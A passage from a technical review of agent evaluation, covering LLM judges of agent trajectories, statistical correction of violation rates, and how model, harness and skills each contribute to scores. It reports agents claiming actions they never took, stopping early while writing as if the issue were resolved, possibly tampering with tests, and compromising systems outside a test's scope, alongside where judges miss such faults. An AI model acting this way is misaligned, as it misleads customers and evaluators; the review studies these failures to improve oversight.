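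The 8B model has the highest recall but is useless for detection, because it flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories. The judge that reads only the final reply has a less obvious version of this problem. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged, yet this judge flagged 34% to 76% of them. It flagged the corresponding clean trials just as often, because the text was the same. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the rate on the faulty versions. For those four kinds of fault, the difference was zero for the reply-only judge and 100 percentage points for the 14B model that checked every step.

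The judge needed to see the steps, but even with them it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises. In one trial, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge read all six steps and declared the trial clean, with a stated confidence of 0.92. Taking a majority vote over three readings tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because most of the missed promises were missed in all three.

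Planted faults are also easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi ran the 14B model as the agent for 60 episodes, and the rules and result check found problems in 13. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, although it had caught almost all planted cases of an agent stopping early. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote as if it had resolved the issue. The judge also flagged 4 of the other 47 episodes, and all 4 contained a repeated call. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the same model was both agent and judge, but the drop is a good reason not to apply the 86% figure to a deployed agent.

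### Long conversations and faults that nobody acts on

Longer trajectories are harder to judge because a violation can depend on events many turns apart. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using scripted scenarios with five to nine user turns. The company's automated check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers found in one batch. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects. The check sometimes caught errors visible in a single turn, such as a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language, but it almost never caught an order confirmation that referred to the wrong earlier proposal.

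The low catch rate mainly reflects a badly connected system rather than the judge's reading ability, and a more capable judge model would not have fixed it. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. Its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use the rubric, and failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed assertion.

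People missed problems in these conversations as well. When two annotators independently labelled 80 of them, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and their agreement was κ = 0.61. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one annotator had missed a real defect. Recall measured against a single reviewer can therefore be too high, because defects that both the reviewer and the judge miss are not counted.

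Length can bias a judge even when it doesn't hide a fault. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges comparing two trajectories may prefer the longer one whether or not the extra steps help, and may overlook a tool call with the wrong values. It is still unclear how quickly accuracy falls with length. Mohammadi's correct trajectories all have six steps, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the same defect in conversations of different lengths. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives judges a much longer task. They must match each of hundreds of steps to one of tens of subgoals and decide whether the step made progress.

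### Finding the failing step

Mohammadi's step-checking judge detected 209 faults in which the agent had carried out a wrong step, and it identified that step every time. It did much worse when the agent had stopped too early. In 34 of those cases, it named a step that did not exist in the trajectory. Some of these answers may have been sensible, since the judge could have meant the missing next action, but the test's labels placed the fault at the last completed step.

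The judge was worse at classifying faults than at finding them. Of the 257 faults it detected, it gave 74 (29%) the wrong label. Some of these labels were defensible. For instance, it often labelled a policy lookup for an invented product as a wrong choice of tool. A developer who reads the trajectory could still find the problem, but a dashboard that counts faults by type would be misleading.

These results come from six-step trajectories with one planted fault each. When a real failure involves several errors, a judge also has to work out which one was decisive, which Mohammadi's test does not measure.

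### How false alarms distort a rare violation rate

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of 10,000 trials. A judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean trials, which sounds respectable. It will flag

- 90 of the 100 violating trials, and
- 495 of the 9,900 clean trials.

That makes 585 flagged trials, or 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. Only 15% of the flagged trials contain a violation. If the agent broke the rule in half of all trials, the same judge would flag 47.5% of them, close to the true rate of 50%.

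The correction comes from writing the flagged share p in terms of the true violation rate v, the recall s and the false-alarm rate f, and then solving for v:

```
p = s × v + f × (1 − v)
v = (p − f) / (s − f)
```

Here v = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the version for LLM judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval. Both papers treat a correct answer as the "positive" case, but here the positive case is a violation.

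In practice, evaluators have to estimate s and f from trials that people have labelled, and small errors in f have a large effect when violations are rare. If the evaluator believed that f was 3% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 3.3%. At 7%, it would be negative. Leaving out some adjustments for small samples, the variance that Lee and colleagues give is

```
Var(v) = [ p(1−p)/n + (1−v)² f(1−f)/m₀ + v² s(1−s)/m₁ ] / (s−f)²
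```

where n is the number of trials the judge read, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and violating trials that people labelled. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 200 and m₁ = 100, the estimate is 1% plus or minus 3.6 percentage points, so it can't rule out zero. About 98% of the variance comes from the labels on clean trials. Narrowing the margin to one point would take roughly 3,500 labelled clean trials. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first and then choosing the mix of labels that narrows the interval most.

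For rare violations, it is often cheaper to have people read the flagged trials. Multiplying the flagged share by the precision they find removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the missed violations:

v = p × precision / s

The expert audit in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* took about 11 minutes per trajectory. At that pace, reading all 585 flagged trials would take 107 hours, and reading 3,500 clean ones would take about 640. Reading a random sample of the flagged trials would take less time. Recall is still hard to estimate, because someone has to find violations that the judge missed. Without an estimate of recall, p × precision gives a minimum for the true violation rate.

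The airline results in *Beyond Task Completion* hold up well. Even without the false alarms that the reviewers found, at least 25% of GPT-5's successes and 74% of Mistral-Large-3's were corrupt by the paper's definition.

*AgentCompass* gives no accuracy figure for its analyser. However, the analyser flagged only 0.8% of DeepSeek-V4-pro's correct solutions on SWE-bench Pro, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.8% of that model's clean ones. False alarms could explain all of DeepSeek's flags. If the false-alarm rate is similar for other models, false alarms explain almost none of GLM-5.2's 39%. That assumption may be wrong, because *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of error rates for several models can bias the comparison if the judge's accuracy differs between them. The bias grows as s − f shrinks.

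No formula can correct the defect rate estimated by a judge that flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that when p = 0, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. Their reviewers found 23 defects in a batch where the judge had flagged none.

### When to grade the path

Evaluators need evidence from the path to support any claim that an agent respects permissions, protects private information or follows required steps, unless the environment records the relevant actions. They also need it for capability claims if the agent could have found the answer online or tampered with the tests. Developers need it to diagnose failures. Both should use fixed rules to check as much of the path as possible. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every planted fault of four kinds but missed every fault of the other two, and they raised no false alarms on the clean trials.

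Evaluators can judge an agent by its result alone when a grader can check the result completely, the agent has no access to the answer or the grader, and side effects can't reach beyond the test environment. A coding task can meet these conditions if its tests are sound and the agent has neither internet access nor the repository's later history.

The harder case is a suspicious path that did no visible harm and may not have affected the result. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that explicitly verified their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. But this is a correlation within the same trials, so it doesn't show whether an agent's path helps predict its later performance once its result is known.

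To test this directly, researchers could collect successful trials from several agents and have two experts label each path as clean or suspicious without knowing which model produced it. The same agents would then repeat the tasks with one relevant change. In coding tasks, the researchers would remove the reference patch and cut off internet access. In refund tasks, the customer would give a false identity. The researchers would have to compare clean and suspicious successes by the same model on the same task, because agents may take more shortcuts on difficult tasks.

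If 80% of the clean successes and 70% of the suspicious ones survived the change, detecting the difference reliably would take about 290 independent trials in each group, and more if many trials came from the same task. Equal survival rates would mean that a suspicious path is little evidence about capability beyond the result. If the rates differed, evaluators could use the gap to decide how much to discount a flagged success, instead of counting all or none of GLM-5.2's flagged solutions.

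## Splitting an agent into model, harness and skills

Whether an evaluator grades the output, the state or the path, the score applies to the whole agent. A developer trying to raise the score, or a buyer choosing between models, also needs to know which part of the agent to credit. An agent is usually divided into the model, the harness and any skills it can load.

### The harness as three procedures

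Wang and colleagues define a harness h as three procedures, (C, U, T), that run a model m on a task x. From the task's starting state s, the harness repeats these steps:

```
while T(s) = 0:
    c = C(s)                        build the context
    a ~ π( · | c)                   draw a response from the model
    (o, s') ~ U( · | s, a; x)       run the action, observe, update the state
    s = s'
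```

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and π( · | c) is the model's distribution of responses to the context c. C selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees. U routes tool calls, checks outputs, collects the observation o and produces the new state s'. It also includes any extra model calls that prepare the next turn, such as a call to summarize old steps. T returns 0 while the trial should continue. An agent is the pair (m, h).

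Under this definition, the model affects the trial only through its responses to the contexts that C builds. If a refund agent violates the shop's policy after 40 steps, the model may have disregarded the policy, or C may have dropped it from the context. An evaluator who has logged each c can check whether the policy was still there.

U is a broad category because it contains both the environment's response and the harness's code. *When Agents Fail* (Shao Zhang, Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two and keeps the environment and the criteria for success outside the harness. It also distinguishes what the model proposes from what the harness executes. For example, if a harness blocks a refund call because nobody has checked the customer's identity, the model has proposed a violation but the agent has not committed one.

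They divide the harness into six interfaces: Observe, Context, Control, Act, Update and Govern. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Yunbei Zhang, Weijie Xu and colleagues (2026) list seven layers that developers should disclose alongside a score. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Procedure | Six interfaces | Seven disclosure layers |
|---|---|---|
| C, build the context | Context: instructions, history, tool descriptions, memory | Context; tool list and schemas under Tool |
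| U, act and update | Observe: make raw feedback readable; Act: turn proposals into operations; Update: save memory and files; Control: retries and recovery; Govern: permissions and validation | Error formats under Tool; retries and rollback under Scheduling; Verification; Governance |
| T, stop | Control: stopping; Govern: budgets | Stopping rule under Scheduling; step and time limits under Execution |
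| Outside the three | None | Sandbox and network access under Execution; logs under Observability |

The definitions differ in ways that affect experiments. For example, Wang and colleagues exclude the time limit from the harness, while the disclosure scheme includes it. Two research teams could therefore both report that they changed only the harness, even if one also changed the time limit.

### One tool call through the harness

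Before an agent can issue a refund, C has to describe the refund tool to the model. Wang and colleagues tested this step with MH-Lab, an experimental harness in which they can switch off one mechanism at a time. In one condition, they hid the tools behind a search function, and the model had to call whatever it found through a general-purpose function named tool_call. In 95 of 96 medical calculation trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found tools but called them directly by name, and the harness rejected the calls. The agent used three times as many tokens and scored about the same.

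The harness then has to parse the model's response for the tool's name and arguments. If the model writes "$80" where the refund tool expects the number 80, one harness may correct the format and another return an error and use up a step. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues built three harnesses for coding tasks that differ in such details. The minimal one has a basic parser that tolerates one malformed output. The improved and full ones also normalise natural variations in the model's wording.

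Suppose the refund call goes through, but the tool returns a timeout. The minimal harness would show the model the raw error. The other two make up to three attempts after a timeout, with growing pauses between them. Retrying is sensible for a file search, but in the refund task it could pay the customer twice before the model sees any error. The trajectory would then contain one request from the model and two payments, and a grader would be wrong to blame the model for the second payment.

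The tool's response then joins the history, which may be too long for the next context. The minimal harness keeps every step, up to about 200,000 tokens. The improved and full harnesses limit the context to 32,000 tokens, summarise old steps and retrieve up to five relevant ones. If the summary omits the timeout, the model can no longer consider it. But having no summaries can be worse. When Wang and colleagues switched them off in MH-Lab, the history overflowed in 67 of 72 browser trials with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the success rate fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. They had set a low context limit so that summaries would matter. In the commercial and open-source harnesses they tested, with normal limits, summaries occurred in only 2% to 5% of trials.

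Self-checks can catch an error before the agent builds on it. The full coding harness checks every step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues found in the logs that agents without these checks sometimes treated a failed command, or a test run that selected no tests, as evidence of progress. The full harness flagged such steps, and the model could correct them. In the refund task, a check for repeated actions would help only if it ran before the second payment, because returning to a checkpoint would not reverse the payment.

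Finally, T ends the trial. A harness may stop as soon as the model sends a message without a tool call, or it may first check that the agent has submitted an answer. A submission check in ZeroClaw, an open-source harness, raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on questions about patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51. The context can also affect when a trial ends, even under the same stopping rule. Removing MH-Lab's planning tool and the plan it displays on every turn cut the median length of GPT-OSS-120B's browser trials from 176.5 turns to 63, and the model's success rate from 0.18 to roughly zero.

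### How an agent finds and loads a skill

A skill's SKILL.md file has a header with the skill's name and a short description, and a body with the instructions. Besides scripts, the skill's directory may contain templates and reference documents. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, describe a loading procedure that the major harnesses broadly share:

1. At the start of a session, the harness scans its skill directories and puts only the names and descriptions into the context.
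2. The model decides from the descriptions whether a skill applies, and requests it.
3. The harness loads the body of that skill.
4. The agent reads the reference files or runs the scripts as it needs them.

An unused skill takes up only a line or two of context, so even a large library uses little of it. The instructions are usually short. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 1,200 tokens in a sample of some 767,000 public skills.

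A skill is separate from both the model and the harness. Adding one leaves the model's weights unchanged, and an evaluator can remove it or move it to another harness without rewriting the loop. A skill has an effect only if the harness lists it and the model chooses it and follows it. In the notation above, a skill changes what C can put into the context, and its scripts add actions that U can run.

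Choosing the right skill gets harder as a library fills with similar ones. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports a test in which a small retrieval model ranked skills by how well their descriptions matched a task. Its top choice was right 70.5% of the time with five similar skills in the pool, 53.4% with 100 similar skills, and 84.1% with 100 randomly chosen skills. An agent that reads the descriptions itself may do better than this retrieval model, but it also has to tell similar skills apart.

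Memory can also distort a test of skills. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and the harnesses Codex and OpenCode read one named AGENTS.md. If such a file already explains how to handle a timeout, adding a refund skill with the same advice will appear to have no effect. Dong and colleagues therefore run each skill condition with memory off and with memory on. They have published this design but no results yet.

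### Measuring what a skill adds

To measure a skill's effect, an evaluator runs the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, with and without the skill. A third condition replaces the skill with a placebo, which is unrelated text of the same length and format. If Y is the average score in each condition, then

```
total effect    =  Y(skill)   − Y(nothing)
content effect  =  Y(skill)   − Y(placebo)
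text effect     =  Y(placebo) − Y(nothing)
```

and the total effect is the sum of the other two. The placebo matters because extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) recommends a length-matched placebo as a default control.

A placebo can accidentally improve an agent's results. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) compared a news-writing skill with a placebo made of general news-writing advice that contained none of the graded rules. A Nemotron model given this advice still produced one of the graded forms in 15 of 43 briefs, compared with 1 without it. A placebo from the same field therefore tests whether the skill's specific rules add anything to general advice. Testing whether the skill helps at all requires a placebo from an unrelated activity.

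Dong and colleagues' design also compares two ways of supplying skills. In one, a person selects the relevant skill, and in the other, the agent has to find it in an installed library. The difference between the two scores shows how much performance is lost when the agent has to find the skill itself. Comparing a hand-picked skill with no skill cannot measure this loss.

### Large gains on SkillsBench

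Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with three trials per task in each condition. Experts had written or chosen the skills, which were not allowed to contain the answer to a specific task. Adding the skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics and operations research (9.7), where the models probably needed less help.

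This average probably overstates how much skills help on an arbitrary task, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference when they built the benchmark. They also acknowledge having no placebo condition. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used the current 87 tasks, only 79 of which were among the 86 in an earlier study. Some of the shared tasks had new instructions, skills or environments.

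Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four successes in 54 trials, so some of these drops may be due to chance. But the trajectories do show plausible causes. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by default, or sent it to a solver it could not debug. Compact skills raised pass rates by 19.0 points, while comprehensive documentation raised them by only 0.7.

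Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Pass rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations tested. Some agents never discovered the skills they had written, some diverted effort from the task to writing skills, and some followed incorrect instructions.

### Public skills that change almost nothing

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found a much smaller effect. They used a language model to write ten coding tasks for each of 98 public software engineering skills, based on what the skill was supposed to help with. They ran every task with and without the skill in four combinations of model and harness, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it.

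Four skills had a statistically significant benefit, two did significant harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. With only ten tasks per skill and one trial per condition, the tests could easily miss a moderate effect. Also, 98 tests at the 5% significance level can produce about five significant results by chance, so the smaller of the six significant effects are doubtful. The two largest are more convincing because they went in the same direction in all four combinations.

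One of these is viper-configuration, which raised its score by 17.7 points. Its tasks were easiest to solve with the Go library Viper. Agents used Viper in all 40 trials with the skill and in 20 of the 40 trials without the skill. In the other 20, they wrote their own configuration loaders, which often failed the checks. The other skill is asyncio-patterns, which lowered its score by 17.0 points.

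A third skill did harm even though its advice was relevant. The task was to write four workflow files in a directory named ci/. Without the skill, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it put them in .github/workflows/, a location it copied from a template, so it failed 14 checks. Missing or misplaced files accounted for 39 of the 118 pairs in which a skill lowered the score by at least 50 points.

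Han and colleagues also report that 40 of the 98 skills switched from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when the model Kimi-K2.6 was moved from Codex to Claude Code. This is weak evidence that a skill's effect depends on the harness, because if no skill had any effect, random variation alone would make about half of them switch.

### When the content matters

Placebo tests help explain why one benchmark shows large gains and the other almost none. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models ordinary programming and data tasks without skills, with three skills retrieved by keyword from a large library, or with a placebo of three irrelevant skills of the same length. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87% of 1,979 tasks without skills, 83% with the retrieved skills and 84% with the placebo, so most of the loss came from the extra text. The retrieved skills did not beat the placebo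 for any of the models.

The result reversed when a task required knowledge the models lacked. Sha and colleagues invented arbitrary rules, such as custom checksums, and wrote each rule only in a skill. The models solved none of these tasks without the skill and 72% to 100% with it. Because the tasks were designed to require a skill, they test whether a model can apply one, not how often real work requires one. Sha and colleagues also tested 18 real skills from the library, each containing details of a particular study. The models recovered the details in 61% to 78% of cases when they received the right skill. They recovered none when they relied on keyword search, which examined only the titles and returned unrelated skills.

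*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested skills that a language model had written for data preparation, database queries, statistics and reporting. The placebo was advice on setting up office supplies. Older models passed 68.3% of tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the skill and 66.9% with the placebo. The content effect, which is the difference between the skill and placebo scores, was 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.4. Like Sha and colleagues, Huang asked for a single response, so their results may not hold for agents that can consult a skill midway through a task.

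Relevant text can hurt an agent's performance if its form is unsuitable. On web tasks about economic data, *EconSkills* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.0% without help and 49.3% with a matching skill. When the agent instead received the raw trajectory of a similar task, its success rate fell to 7.0%, and its average trial shrank from about 20 steps to 8. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a skill's instructions matter. On logic and mathematics problems, renaming a skill largely preserved its effect, but replacing the instructions under the same name removed the largest gains.

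| Study | Skills tested | No skill | Skill | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Expert-selected, 18 combinations | 33.9% | 50.5% | Not tested |
| Han and colleagues | 98 public coding skills | 76.6% | 76.9% | Not tested |
| Huang | Four written by a model | 68.3% | 67.5% | 66.9% |
| Sha and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 | Retrieved by keyword | 87% | 83% | 84% |
| Sha and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 | The one containing a needed rule | 0% | 72% | 0% |
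| *EconSkills* | Matched to the web task | 41.0% | 49.3% | Not tested |

Han and colleagues measured the share of checks passed, while the others measured the share of tasks solved, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The results are consistent with the idea that a skill helps when it contains a procedure or fact the agent needs and would otherwise miss. If so, a skill's value also depends on the agent using it. A skill for the JavaScript testing tool Vitest raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.4-mini by 41.3 points, mainly because the agent then installed the software it needed to run the tests. The other three combinations of harness and model usually installed it without the skill and showed little or no reliable gain.

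Weaker models may also need different instructions. *Skill Transfer* (2026) tested weaker agents with skills in their original form, then with versions adapted using trajectories from stronger agents. In six of eight combinations, the weaker agents did worse with the original skill than with no skill. On a spreadsheet benchmark, where the original skill did help, GPT-4.1-mini solved 15.5% of tasks with no skill, 25.5% with the original and 48.5% with the adapted version.

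When a skill lowers an agent's score, the developer needs the trajectory to learn why. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) reports lower scores with the skill in 87 of 947 paired cases. In some of these the trial itself had broken down, and in others the agent found the skill but skipped its checks or gave an incomplete answer. The skill needs a better description if the agent never finds it, or better instructions if the agent finds it but misuses it.

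### Where the parts overlap

The division into model, harness and skills is blurred in practice because developers can put the same behaviour in any of them. To prevent double refunds, they could train the model to look up the payment after a timeout, make the harness block a second refund, or write a skill with the right procedure. The skill could even include a script that looks up the payment and issues the refund only if none exists. That script does the same work as a tool or a harness rule, but in a test with and without the skill, its effect would be counted as the skill's. Li and colleagues found that scripts with well-chosen default settings recurred in the skills behind the ten largest gains on SkillsBench.

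The border between model and harness is also unclear when a harness uses several models. In Aider, an open-source coding harness, an "architect" model proposes changes and an "editor" model carries them out. Guo and colleagues represent such a system with a set of models in place of a single m, so "the model" no longer identifies one component. Even a single model can do more than choose actions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model being tested also summarised its own history. Swapping models therefore changed the summariser too, so the measured difference between models includes how well each one summarises. Using the same summariser throughout would have removed that part of the difference.

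Training also makes it harder to separate the model from the harness. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models in interactive environments to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors, tasks that harnesses used to handle. Developers can also use records of an agent's work to update the model and the harness together. A model trained this way may have learned the tool formats and conventions of one harness, in which case part of that harness's benefit is in the model's weights. Shao Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the ability to work with a given harness as a capability of the model.

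*Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to build coding harnesses. It ran them all in OpenCode, an open-source harness, because Claude Code and Codex might favour the models that Anthropic and OpenAI developed alongside them. It then tested the finished harnesses with a script in place of a language model. The script sends fixed responses, such as a request to read a file through a link that leads outside the permitted directory, and the grader checks what the harness does. GPT-6 Astra's harnesses did best, passing 53.05% of 328 tests. Using a script separates the harness from the model about as cleanly as possible, but the tests measure only whether a harness follows its specification, not whether its features would help a particular model complete a task.

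Yunbei Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who presents a score as a comparison of models has to account for the harness. They accept that separating the parts is artificial for decisions about deployment, since customers use the whole agent. Their argument is sound, because an evaluator can always replace one part, hold the others fixed and measure the difference. However, it is not always possible to divide a score into fixed shares for each part.

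SkillsBench provides an example. Claude Opus 4.7 had these pass rates in two harnesses, Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands:

| | No skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% |

Moving from OpenHands without skills to Claude Code with skills adds 19.1 points. If the evaluator adds the skills first, they account for 11.0 points and the change of harness for 8.1. If the evaluator changes the harness first, it accounts for 0.9 points and the skills for 18.2. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the skills helped more in Claude Code than in OpenHands. The model may have learned to use skills in Anthropic's own harness, or Claude Code may load them better, but these results don't show which.

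## Fixed, native or crossed harnesses

Changing the harness can change which model ranks higher. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scores 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scores 83.1%. When both run in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's team, Claude Fable 5 leads by 80.4% to 78.2%. The margins of error are around two points, so neither order is certain. Some evaluators would compare the Terminus 2 scores, because only the model differs. Others would compare each model in its developer's own harness. A third group would also run GPT-5.5 in Claude Code and Claude Fable 5 in Codex, and report every score.

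### One harness for every model

Kapoor and colleagues built the HAL agent leaderboard because hardly anyone had compared models under equal conditions. Only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had earlier results for four or more of their models in the same harness.

To work with HAL, an agent harness must provide one function, run(input), which takes the tasks and returns the agent's responses. HAL's software starts the machines, applies the graders and counts tokens and costs. A translation layer lets the same harness call models from different companies, so a tester can swap the model without changing the prompts, tools or loop. Every model on a given benchmark runs in the same harness or harnesses, but these differ between benchmarks. On coding issues, for example, every model runs in SWE-Agent, and on one set of web tasks every model runs in both BrowserUse and SeeAct. Kapoor and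 colleagues have since paused adding new models.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter essay from December 2025, gives similar advice. It says a standard harness, such as the small open-source coding harness mini-SWE-agent, is usually enough for comparing models. It warns that adapting the harness to each model risks "hill-climbing", or adjusting the software to raise the score on those particular tasks.

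When the harness is fixed and only the model changes, a difference in scores comes from the model or from chance, not from one company's larger engineering budget. A buyer needs this comparison when choosing a model for an agent whose harness is already settled. Ideally the buyer would run the test in that harness, because a ranking in mini-SWE-agent may not hold in another one.

The main objection to a fixed harness is that every harness suits some models better than others. On HAL's web tasks, Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct, so using only one of them would have favoured one company's models. HAL's December 2025 post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* says the team's assumption that models and harnesses are only loosely coupled may no longer hold. Before any corrections to the grading, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in HAL's CORE-Agent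 and 78% in Claude Code, whereas the older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

The team's two possible explanations are that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, and that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. If the second is right, a fixed harness favours the generation of models it was written for.

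Keeping a harness fixed also takes more judgement than it seems. HAL's developers had to repair several harnesses after OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models. In its own SWE-bench Verified tests, Epoch AI runs models in a simple loop with a command line, a file editor in Anthropic's format and a patch tool in OpenAI's format. All the models share this loop, but newer OpenAI models use OpenAI's native versions of some tools. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the harness, the environments and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default graph because they were no longer comparable.

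### Each model in its own or best harness

People who code with Claude often use Claude Code, and the equivalent product for GPT models is Codex. Testing a model in its own product shows a company what it would get if it deployed the two together. Epoch AI's essay also recommends leading products for assessing frontier capabilities, because a plain harness may not bring out everything a model can do. Epoch AI now publishes Claude Code and Codex results alongside those from its standard loop.

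A model does not always score highest in the harness its developer built. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 scored highest in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra did not score highest in Codex on any. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's best performance therefore has to try several harnesses.

Critics object that this brings unequal tuning into the comparison. A large developer can train its model inside its own harness and employ a team to improve both, while the developer of a small open model may have to use a general-purpose harness. The gap between their scores then reflects engineering effort as well as model quality.

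Supporters reply that customers receive the tuning along with the model. *CORE-Bench is solved* points out that model developers have a systematic advantage in building harnesses because they can fine-tune their models to fit. Anyone who buys the model and harness together benefits from this. A shared harness also reflects tuning, because its author developed it with certain models in mind.

This reply is convincing for a choice between whole systems if the developer did not tune the harness on the benchmark. Otherwise, part of the gain may disappear on the customer's own tasks. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. Yao and colleagues did this in Harness-Bench. Giving each model its own harness raised the share of unseen tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over a single shared harness, but barely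 changed the mean score.

Separate tasks also help with the bias that comes from reporting only a model's best score. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard, for example, lists only the best combination for each model. If a model does equally well in five harnesses and each score has a standard error of two points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, while a model with only one entry will have no such upward bias.

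Risk assessors need to know how capable a model could be, so a low score in a poor harness is false reassurance. METR usually measures AI capabilities with two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several model calls propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Some readers doubted that these harnesses could match commercial products, so METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with two such products. It found no significant advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or for Codex with GPT-5.

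The products may have been at a disadvantage because their developers designed them for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many trials by offering to do more work if the user wanted it, although there was no user. METR also checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but quadrupling the budget to 32 million hardly changed the preliminary result.

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did no better than ReAct on one set of tasks but far better than CORE-Agent on another. ReAct leaves most decisions to the model, whereas CORE-Agent gives it detailed instructions. The results are consistent with those instructions holding Opus 4.5 back, but they don't prove it.

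Even the best score an assessor finds is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later build a better harness. A commercial product can also contain safeguards that hide what the model would do without them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI on how often OpenAI's models compromise computer systems outside a test's scope. The measured tendency could be more than 100 times lower in a production harness with its system prompt than in OpenAI's research setup. Testing the product is right for judging its risk, but an assessor who wants to know what the model could do without safeguards needs another harness.

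### Every model in every harness

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues consider two ways of comparing models valid. Evaluators can use one fixed harness for all the models, or run each of several models with each of several harnesses and report every result. The second method requires at least two models and two harnesses, with the same task order, execution environment, evaluation script, model settings and stopping rules throughout. The harnesses must differ in something likely to affect reliability, such as how they compress the history or report tool errors. Zhang and colleagues also ask evaluators to report how often two models swap ranks between harnesses, along with the scores.

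A made-up grid shows what this adds:

| | Harness P | Harness Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 51% |
| Model B | 57% | 66% |

A company whose product already runs on P should buy model A, while one that can choose both the model and the harness should deploy model B in Q. A risk assessor learns that A can reach at least 62% and B at least 66%. If P is A's own harness and Q is B's, a comparison of native systems would report only those two scores. The company on P might then buy B and score five points lower than it would have with A.

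The choice of harnesses in a grid affects how much it can show about the causes of a difference. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues wrote their own harnesses, so they know which mechanisms differ between them. Yao and colleagues crossed seven existing harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, with ten models. They gave every harness the same files, a limit of 150 turns and the same threshold for compressing long contexts, but didn't change its prompts, tools or recovery rules. If one of these products beats another, the scores don't show which of their many differences is responsible. Shao Zhang and colleagues, who also cross existing harnesses, accept this limit and compare complete combinations of model and harness.

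The obvious objection is cost, because the number of trials multiplies:

trials = models × harnesses × tasks × trials per task

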